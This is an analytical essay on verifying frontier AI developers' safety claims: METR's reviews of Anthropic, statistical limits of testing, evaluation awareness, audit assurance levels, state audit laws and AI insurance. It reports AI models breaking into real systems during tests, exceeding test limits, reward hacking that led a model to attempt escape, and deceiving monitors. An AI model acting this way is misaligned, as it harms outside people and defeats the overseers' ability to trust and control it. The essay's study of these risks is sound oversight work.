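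Several weak layers of a safety argument can together make a strong one if they are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, a 10% chance that it could act unnoticed and a 10% chance that the safeguards fail. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1%. But a model that was good at deception could hide its abilities in one test, behave well in another and then fool the safeguards too. Multiplying the chances would then understate the risk. Rating agencies made a similar mistake before 2008, when they underestimated how often loans would default together. Anthropic states its claims in words such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", so readers cannot calculate the combined risk themselves.

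### Who set the terms

Anthropic requested the review and had already chosen the dangers, models and cut-off date covered by the risk report that METR worked from. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, had more information when it reviewed the weapons section of Anthropic's February risk report. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, SecureBio received 110 pages of extra material and answers to more than 70 questions.

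Anthropic could veto METR's review or cut any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that it cut nothing. Its comments led them to clarify some wording and improve the method of an experiment, but did not change any of their conclusions. The veto matters even if it is unused, because readers never hear of the reviews that a developer blocks. If a developer blocked every harsh review, the published ones would be favourable whatever the truth. Anthropic does not seem to have used its veto this way, since it allowed a harsh review shortly before its share offering.

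Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations. Developers do give it access to their models and free *tokens*, the units in which they meter use. METR therefore had no fee to lose by giving a bad verdict, whereas TÜV SÜD's staff in Brazil allegedly feared losing their contracts with Vale. But METR could lose the access it needs to assess unreleased models.

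Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic under the independence rules for accountants. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The review METR published a month later was fairly critical, which is some evidence that social ties do not determine its conclusions. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can end METR's role as reviewer, while a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

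### A low risk, mainly because the models were limited

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But Jurkovic and colleagues attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

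The reason for the low rating matters to investors as much as the rating does. If safeguards had kept the risk low, they might also do so for the next model. If the risk was low because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, each more capable model removes some of that protection, and Anthropic's revenue depends on releasing more capable models.

The doubt about the methods reduces what anyone can learn from the report. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer's risk is high, and the developer then publishes a report that says "low". If its methods would catch a high risk nine times out of ten, the investor can lower the 10% to about 1%. If they would catch it only three times out of ten, the chance falls only to about 7%. (Both figures assume that a developer with low risk always reports it correctly.)

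METR first criticized Anthropic's test of *covert capabilities*, a model's ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. Anthropic used the results to estimate whether its models could evade monitoring when used inside the company. According to 春夏冬, METR thought the test was a poor measure of this because it left out some kinds of deception, such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Models later did this in real incidents. Some of those incidents also involved severe misalignment that nobody knew about and that appears only in certain situations, a category Anthropic had argued was unlikely to cause much harm. METR concluded that the incidents cast doubt on that line of argument.

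The passages that Anthropic withheld from the public described earlier cases of concerning behaviour and how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR thought that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and that models posed a higher risk of sabotaging safety research in two of the ways Anthropic had considered. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items. An investor who read only the public risk report therefore got too favourable a picture. Reading METR's review as well would have shown the investor this, but not how far off the picture was.

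METR's main recommendations were that Anthropic have people attack its whole monitoring system to look for gaps, and that it add to its list of dangers the possibility that AI could undermine the company's own decisions about safety.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments several times. In October 2025 it assessed a pilot report in which Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by two earlier models very low but not negligible (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers thought the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR can reject much of an argument and still agree with the conclusion because it has its own view of what current models can do. That view may be well informed, but investors cannot check it.

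### What a financial auditor can check against

A financial auditor can usually check a claim against a *ground truth*, an independently established fact. If a company says it has $500 million in a bank account, the auditor writes to the bank, and the bank replies to the auditor directly. In 2020 two banks in the Philippines said that documents showing they held €1.9 billion for Wirecard, a German payments company, were false, and Wirecard collapsed within days. Its auditor had approved its accounts for years, so the check only helps if someone does it properly. Someone checking whether an AI model is misaligned has no third party like a bank that already knows the answer.

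Auditors also share definitions. Accounting standards set out what counts as revenue and when a company may record it, so two auditors who see the same contracts should reach similar figures. Evaluators have no such standard for "catastrophic", "misaligned" or "low".

Evaluators also have no agreed threshold for how large an error must be to matter. A financial auditor decides in advance how large a mistake would matter to readers of the accounts, often starting from about 5% of pre-tax profit. At a company that earns $2 billion before tax, that is $100 million, so the auditor can let a $3 million mistake pass. Two evaluators could both call a risk low when one means a 1 in 100 chance and the other means 1 in 100,000.

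A financial auditor can also check figures against later events. If a company says at the end of December that customers owe it $80 million, the auditor can look at how much they paid by March. Some figures are forecasts, such as the losses a bank expects on its loans, but thousands of borrowers repay or default over the next few years, and the bank can then see how far off its forecast was. Years without an AI catastrophe reveal much less about whether a risk estimate was accurate. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 5% every year, there would be a 77% chance of five years passing without one.

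### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Evaluators try to make up for the missing outcome by running many tests. Suppose a model does nothing dangerous in 3,000 tasks. If *p* is its true chance of doing something dangerous on each task, the chance of 3,000 clean results is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.001. Statisticians call this value of *p*, about one failure per 1,000 tasks, the 95% upper bound.

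The bound is less reassuring when many people use the model. A million similar uses at a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 1,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but 3,000 tests cannot establish that. The bound falls only in proportion to the number of tests:

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in a million similar uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1 in 100 | About 10,000 |
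| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | About 100 |
| 3,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 |

A model that fails an average of once in 10,000 tasks would pass all 3,000 tests about 74% of the time, yet fail around 100 times in a million uses. For the worst harms, one failure may be enough. Evaluators also can't let a model shut down a real power grid to see whether it would, so they count milder acts that might lead to such a disaster. Someone then has to judge how closely those acts are related to the disaster.

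The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent of each other and resemble ordinary use. If an evaluator runs each of 30 scenarios 100 times, it has 3,000 results. But if the model always reacts to a given scenario the same way, the results cover only 30 independent cases, and the bound rises to about 1 in 10.

Small details of a test can change its result. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic warned in November that scores may depend on whether questions are multiple-choice and how the answers are arranged. A model may also respond well to the first message of a conversation and badly by the fifth, which single-question tests miss. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the most concerning behaviour has appeared only in deliberately constructed stress tests, and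 that researchers cannot fully explain it. Without an explanation, it is hard to estimate how often ordinary use will create the same conditions.

### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness can undermine the bound even if the test tasks look exactly like ordinary ones. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believed. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how AI systems may become harder to audit before release and to monitor afterwards. They wrote it for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

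Evaluation awareness could weaken the evidence from the 3,000 clean tests. If the model never fails when it suspects a test, and suspects one 96% of the time (a figure chosen for illustration), only 120 of the results show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Those 120 clean results put the upper bound on its failure rate at about 1 in 40, which would allow nearly 25,000 failures in a million uses instead of 1,000. If the model suspected every test, the 3,000 results would set no upper bound.

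This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that the model never suspects a test while serving customers and that suspicion changes its behaviour completely. Either assumption could be false. If a model notes that it could be in a test but then acts as it would have anyway, the original bound of 1 in 1,000 still holds. But the test results look the same whether or not suspicion changes the model's behaviour. Evaluators also may not know which 120 results to trust, because a model does not necessarily write down everything that influences it.

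Comparing tests with records of ordinary use helps reveal common faults, but a rare harm may not have happened yet or may have gone unnoticed.

### Undiscovered abilities, new versions and redactions

A test can show that a model is able to do something but not that it is unable, because another evaluator might succeed with better instructions, better tools or more time. The same applies to tests of safeguards. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's testers needed only minutes to find a general way around one generation of models' safety rules and several hours for a later generation, a roughly 40-fold improvement. They still found some weakness in every system they tested. A tester who stopped after one hour might have reported that the later safeguards could not be broken.

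Test results also go out of date. METR's October review covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, four months before the prospectus took effect. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. Even if a model's weights stay the same, the developer may connect it to new tools or give it more freedom to act. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues for regular assessments of a whole company, which it finds much more promising for assessing misalignment than assessments of a single model when it goes on sale. Company-wide assessments would also cover models that only the developer's staff use.

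The developer decides what evaluators see. For an assessment published on 5 November, METR received much more information than for the October review, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR submitted about 100 pages to Anthropic, which removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a few cases, Anthropic also refused to provide information because it was too sensitive.

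Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might help competitors speed up their own research, which would add to the danger (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). This concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave investors relying on METR's word, because few people outside Anthropic could show it if METR were wrong.

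Anthropic has since given one METR team better terms. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees would get roughly the same access as its own risk team, with company computers and office space. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, the design of the models, because METR also works with Anthropic's competitors. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic can no longer block publication, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information and makes the final decision on what qualifies. METR may say publicly what access it received.

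### Tests that reached the internet

Several incidents in 2026 showed how much an audit before release can miss. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left it on the open internet. According to Kommersant's *Anthropic нагоняет страху*, Anthropic said in its warnings to investors that one model had gained administrator access, changed system settings and read a user's personal information.

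Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on 30 July after searching about 141,000 test transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, it discovered that the search had left out some tests with internet access, and among them it found the fourth case, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody had noticed this case when Anthropic released that model, or in March, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the model's sabotage risk, so neither organisation could take it into account. METR had warned in that review that evaluation awareness might weaken Anthropic's assessment.

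In the four cases, models that had been told they were in a test harmed real systems. This is the reverse of the usual worry about evaluation awareness, which is that a model will behave well because it recognises a test. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first analysis identified two possible faults in the models, recklessness and a tendency to explain away evidence that contradicted their first assumption, in this case evidence that the systems were real. A real website also had the same name as one of the invented targets, which made the mistake easier to make.

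People disagree about how much blame the models deserve. According to thezvi, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" but later walked this back. The misconfiguration cannot explain a separate case, because AISI deliberately allowed internet access in its own test of Mythos 5. The model was asked to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the test's intended limits in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

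AISI found the 21% rate (nine out of 43) on a hacking task, without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models, so it doesn't mean that one customer in five faces the same danger. The result does show that the tendency exists and that customers depend on the safeguards to contain it, which METR doubted the risk report had established.

Anthropic also looked for causes in its training methods. A model in training is rewarded for completing tasks, and it may learn to get the reward by a shortcut. In the spring, Anthropic reviewed its training tasks and found that more than 10% had problems, including rewards for shortcuts, broken tasks and wrong settings. It then deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed shortcuts. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, which it had done to a lesser degree, if at all,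 before this training. A reviewer who sees only the finished model could easily miss a cause like this, which is a good argument for letting evaluators examine training records.

### What a reviewer can verify today

A developer's conduct is much easier to verify than the safety of its models. Conduct leaves records, and there is often a known answer. A reviewer with enough access could check statements like these:

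| The developer's statement | What a reviewer can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "We ran this test on this version before release" | Raw results, their dates and the exact version | Whether the model behaves the same way outside the test |
| "A filter blocks attempts to leave the test environment" | Whether the filter is switched on, and whether it stops a set of trial attempts | How many attempts of a new kind it would miss |
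| "We followed our approval procedure" | The approval records for every release | Whether the procedure is strict enough |
| "We reported every serious incident that we found" | Internal logs, and the dates and contents of the reports | Incidents that nobody recognised |

A developer also releases few enough models for a reviewer to check every approval, whereas no reviewer can examine every future use of a model. If no approval is missing, the reviewer does not need a statistical upper bound on the number missing.

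The last row of the table is the hardest to check, because a developer can report only what it finds. After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known cases again and no others as serious. A reviewer could test such a search by hiding 100 invented incidents among the transcripts. If the search found 90, it would probably miss about 10% of incidents like them. But real incidents may be harder to spot than invented ones. A Claude model was also looking for misconduct by other Claude models, and they might all fail to recognize the same kinds of misconduct.

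Whether a developer has crossed a threshold in its safety framework should also be checkable, but only if the threshold is precisely defined. Three days after Anthropic told investors that it was close to its threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress", METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as thinking that Anthropic had already reached "dramatic acceleration", though this was her own reading of her colleagues' findings.

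They may all have been looking at much the same evidence. A rate of progress 1.9 times the earlier one is dramatic to some readers and not to others, and METR could not say with confidence how much of the increase came from AI. If the policy had set the threshold at twice the earlier rate, measured on a named set of tests, METR could have reported that its best estimate was just below the threshold and that its margin of error extended well above it. Investors could then have known whether Anthropic was applying its own rule, though still not whether the models were safe.

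## The proposal for independent audits of AI developers

METR reviews Anthropic with Anthropic's permission, and no US law yet in force requires a developer to admit an outside reviewer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a profession of independent auditors for AI developers, similar to the one that checks companies' accounts. Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI. Some of his 47 co-authors work for organisations that could gain work from the plan, including METR, the evaluator Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company.

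### What auditors would examine

Auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

The proposal calls for audits of the whole company, an approach METR also favours, because a correct finding about one model can be misleading. A model that refuses to plan a cyberattack may still carry one out if other software splits the job into innocent-looking steps. Safeguards on a public product also give little protection if thieves can copy the model from a poorly guarded server.

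Auditors would need access to computing records, training logs and minutes of decisions as well as the models, and they would need to interview staff. Computing records can expose omissions from a developer's disclosures. If the developer's chips ran for 100 million hours and its disclosed projects account for 80 million, the auditors would have to ask what used the rest. To protect secrets, auditors could work at the developer's offices on monitored computers. If a developer refused access without a good reason, the auditors would draw unfavourable conclusions from the refusal. The board would get the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditors had confirmed was fair.

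### Four levels of assurance

*Assurance* is an independent party's stated degree of confidence in a claim, reached by a defined procedure. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with costs that they call loose estimates:

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What an investor could conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | The auditor found no glaring problem in that system | Other models, or anything the company concealed |
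| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Internal records, staff interviews, models without their safeguards | The developer ran its tests as described and followed its procedures in the cases sampled | Cases outside the sample, or sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Everything, with continuous monitoring | The developer is probably not hiding a major training run or safety gap | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
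| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Even a determined cheat would probably have been caught | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

A high assurance level means that the auditor is confident in the conclusion, which may be that the safeguards are poor. An investor who sees "AAL-3" on the cover still has to read the report to learn what the auditor concluded.

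The two lower levels are weak against fraud. An AAL-1 audit of Volkswagen that tested its diesel cars on a treadmill and relied on the company's word for everything else would probably have passed them. For now, Brundage and colleagues still recommend these levels, with AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if somebody invested heavily in the methods.

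### Pilots since January 2026

Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's November 2026 assessment, which included staff interviews and unreleased test scores, came closer to the access that AAL-2 requires. But AAL-2 also requires the auditor to repeat a sample of the developer's tests and rely mainly on evidence it gathered itself. No published audit appears to have claimed AAL-2 or higher.

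On 15 January, Brundage announced AVERI, a nonprofit institute to promote independent audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). The Decoder reported that AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. Brundage explained in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute has planned pilot audits but does not aim to become an auditor itself. Existing evaluators are short of resources and see little of how developers build their models, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*.

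On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House. They agreed that each company should have an outside auditor or evaluator check whether its safety controls work, and have an independent board committee follow up on the findings. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord is not legally binding, names no auditors and sets no standard for what they must test.

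### What financial auditing can offer

Financial auditors distinguish two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, which is high but not absolute, they test records, seek confirmation from outsiders and state that in their opinion the accounts are fairly presented. Listed US companies need this for their annual accounts. For *limited assurance*, auditors mostly question managers and compare figures, then state only that nothing they saw suggests a material error. Andersen's comfort letter to WorldCom's banks in 2000 gave limited assurance, as does a typical AAL-1 conclusion that "we found no evidence" of a danger. An AAL-2 auditor could come close to reasonable assurance on the procedures it sampled.

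The profession's current rules largely date from the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001. Enron had hidden debts in partnerships, and in 2000 it had paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board sets auditing standards and can fine or ban auditors. It inspects the work of the largest firms every year and of smaller ones at least every three years. The act also barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, limited lead partners to five years with the same client, and moved the power to hire the auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors.

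Congress did not remove the central conflict of interest, which is that the audited company pays the auditor. It also did not require companies to change audit firms periodically or give investors a new right to sue auditors. Inspections have not made audits reliable either. In 2023, PCAOB inspectors found that 46% of the audits they examined lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion, though inspectors tend to pick riskier audits. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, paid $50 million in 2019, partly for altering past work after former PCAOB staff told it which audits would be inspected.

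Brundage and colleagues want a similar overseer for AI auditors, and urgent research into ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the developer. Auditors would find it harder to stay independent in AI because there are so few potential clients. Financial auditors often treat a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to independence. An auditor with five equal clients gets 20% of its fees from each, and would need seven to fall below 15%. It could take on customers outside frontier AI, but would have less time to keep up with the most advanced models.

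### Two audit opinions

Suppose an auditor has spent six months at a developer. On whether the developer followed its safety framework, the auditor could write:

> We examined whether the Company followed version 4 of its safety framework in 2026. We matched all 22 model releases in its billing records to its test results and approvals. In our opinion, the Company followed the framework in all material respects, except that it released one model nine days before completing a required test of cyberattack skills. We give no opinion on whether the framework is strict enough or whether the models are safe.

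Investors would rather read this:

> We tested the Company's main model. In our opinion, the model is safe and will not contribute to a catastrophe.

An auditor with enough access could sign the opinion on the framework today because that opinion concerns conduct that leaves records. Another auditor with the same records should find the same nine days.

Nobody could responsibly sign the opinion on safety, because there is no ground truth to check it against. The auditor could say only that "nothing came to our attention", but an auditor who had barely looked could truthfully say the same. It could also offer a reasoned judgement, as METR did when it agreed that Anthropic's risk was low, but another expert could disagree and no record would show who was right.

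A developer can get a favorable opinion on its framework by writing an undemanding one. If the framework requires only that managers "consider" the risks, a one-page memo is enough to comply. Audits could even encourage vague rules, because an auditor cannot catch a developer breaking a rule if nobody can measure compliance with it. An auditor should therefore list the rules it could not test, such as Anthropic's threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress", instead of accepting the company's reading of them.

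The audit would still give investors evidence they rarely have now of what a developer's directors knew. If the auditor reported the nine-day gap to the board and the developer kept telling investors that it always finishes its tests before release, the directors could hardly claim they had not known.

### Laws on outside verification

Illinois is the first state to require these audits. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that its governor signed the law on 6 July despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. This was the position of the main measures in early December 2026:

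| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year | Signed, with audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Lets the state designate expert auditors, whom developers may choose to hire | Signed on 9 September, with criteria for auditors due by 1 May 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | Requires auditors who check compliance with state AI law to register | Signed on 9 September, compulsory from 2029 |
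| Virginia HB 797 | Orders a study of how to license auditors | Enacted, and could lead to a bill in early 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (US Congress) | Would require an independent body to judge developers' safety protocols | Before Congress in September, not known to have passed |
| White House accord | Commits the signatories to outside checks of their controls | Signed on 29 September, not binding |

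The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mostly requires the kind of opinion an auditor can give. The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law, which includes following the developer's own framework, and must describe any material deviations. The same part of the law, like SB 53, bans false statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor would also have to consider whether a claim such as "the risk is low" was misleading. Because honest and reasonable statements are exempt, the auditor could check what evidence the developer had at the time without deciding how high the risk is.

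Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do under the rules passed after Enron. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, after removing trade secrets and security details. Investors may therefore not see some of the most useful evidence, as happened with METR's November assessment.

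The penalties are low. A developer that skips its audit faces up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while an AAL-2 audit might cost more than $1 million. Investors cannot sue under the law, and a fall in share value does not count as property damage when the state decides whether a risk is catastrophic.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The objection is weaker when auditors check release dates than when they judge whether safeguards are adequate. It applies more strongly to the FRONTIER Act, under which the independent body would decide whether a developer's protocols keep catastrophic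 risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI backs that requirement but not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

California rewards audits but does not require them. The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have given developers immunity from civil suits over harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May, the bill instead told courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). In the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a suit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. This retreat is sensible while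 auditors lack agreed standards, because immunity would have made a carelessly issued certificate extremely valuable. BSA, a software industry group, opposed even a later version of the bill as premature and argued that it did too little to ensure that auditors were competent.

### What auditors should owe

An auditor can make a mistake in either direction. If it is too kind to a developer, investors may lose money and sue. If it is too harsh, the developer's shares may fall and the developer may sue. Lawmakers could choose among four rules, with these likely effects:

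| Rule | Care | Price | Supply of auditors | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability for negligence | High, if the auditor has enough money to lose | Highest | Wealthy firms may stay away | Narrow and heavily hedged opinions |
| Liability up to a cap | Fairly high, if the cap is well above the fee | Moderate, because firms can insure the risk | Larger | Some hedging |
| Safe harbour for following a standard | As good as the standard, with little reason to do more | Lower | Large, once a standard exists | Easier to criticise, but auditors may ignore problems outside the standard |
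| No liability | Depends on reputation | Lowest | Largest, including poor auditors | Criticism costs nothing, and neither does flattery |

In *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983), New Jersey's Supreme Court let people sue a negligent auditor if it should have foreseen that they would rely on its work. The court reasoned that auditors would take more care and could insure themselves. The state's legislature reversed the rule in 1995. In 2004, the Columbia scholar John Coffee proposed that auditors should pay for false accounts even without negligence, up to a multiple of what the client had paid them. Germany also caps auditors' liability, and after the Wirecard scandal it raised the limit for ordinary negligence in audits of listed companies from €4 million to €16 million. Brundage and colleagues favour a safe harbour for auditors who follow best practice, provided that victims still have somebody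 to sue. Rating agencies came closest to arguing for no liability when they claimed that free-speech law protected their ratings.

Under full liability, the auditors most willing to audit AI developers would be those least able to pay damages. Suppose each audit carries a 1 in 200 chance of a $1 billion negligence judgment. A large accounting firm that could pay the judgment would face an expected cost of $5 million, several times the likely fee, so it would charge far more or refuse the work, as rating agencies refused to let prospectuses quote their ratings. A small evaluator with $20 million in assets would face an expected cost of only $100,000, because it would go bankrupt before paying the rest. With a $10 million cap, both would face an expected cost of $50,000.

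A safe harbour for auditors depends on a standard for their work. A standard for checking records could borrow from financial auditing, but none yet exists for judging models. The case for protection is strongest when a developer sues over honest criticism, because a small auditor might otherwise soften its report. Investors who relied on a careless report have a better claim to compensation, and capping damages would let them recover some of it without driving auditors away. The safe harbour need not cover fraud claims, because honest auditors don't need that protection.

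### Insurance as another check

Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers will use audits to set premiums, and that the premiums will give investors a regularly updated measure of a developer's risk. An insurer loses money if it misjudges that risk, so it has a reason to assess the developer carefully.

Many insurers have instead moved to exclude AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for directors' liability policies that applies to claims over a company's statements about AI. If an AI developer's policy included this exclusion, its directors could have no cover for lawsuits over false safety disclosures. Specialist insurers do sell AI cover, mainly to businesses that use AI. Armilla, working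 with insurers at Lloyd's of London, covers losses when a chatbot or other AI tool performs much worse than it did in earlier tests.

Developers need much larger policies. OpenAI reportedly had about $300 million of cover for AI risks in 2025, less than a third of the $1 billion of property damage that Illinois counts as catastrophic. Besides its warning about insurers' capacity, Anthropic told investors that insurers may lack the expertise to cover a catastrophe and that its own cover may be inadequate, CBS News reported.

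Even where cover exists, the premium is a poor measure of safety. Suppose an insurer charges a developer $12 million a year for $400 million of cover and needs $4 million of that for costs and profit. The remaining $8 million implies a 2% chance of a full payout. If a rival pays $16 million for the same cover, and the insurer's costs and profit are the same, the implied chance is 3%. The rival may have more dangerous models, but it may also have more customers, or the insurer may know less about it. The policy would pay only $400 million even if an accident cost $40 billion, so the premium also doesn't reflect how bad the worst accidents could be. Outsiders seldom learn what a company pays for insurance.

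Premiums are more informative when insurers have many claims to learn from, as they do with cars. Insurers may soon have enough claims over everyday failures, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files, to see whether audited developers have fewer such failures. Brundage and colleagues accept that insurance suits these operational risks better than the dangers of developing frontier models. For a catastrophe that has never happened, an insurer would have to rely on the same tests and expert judgement as the auditor, so its premium would add little independent evidence.
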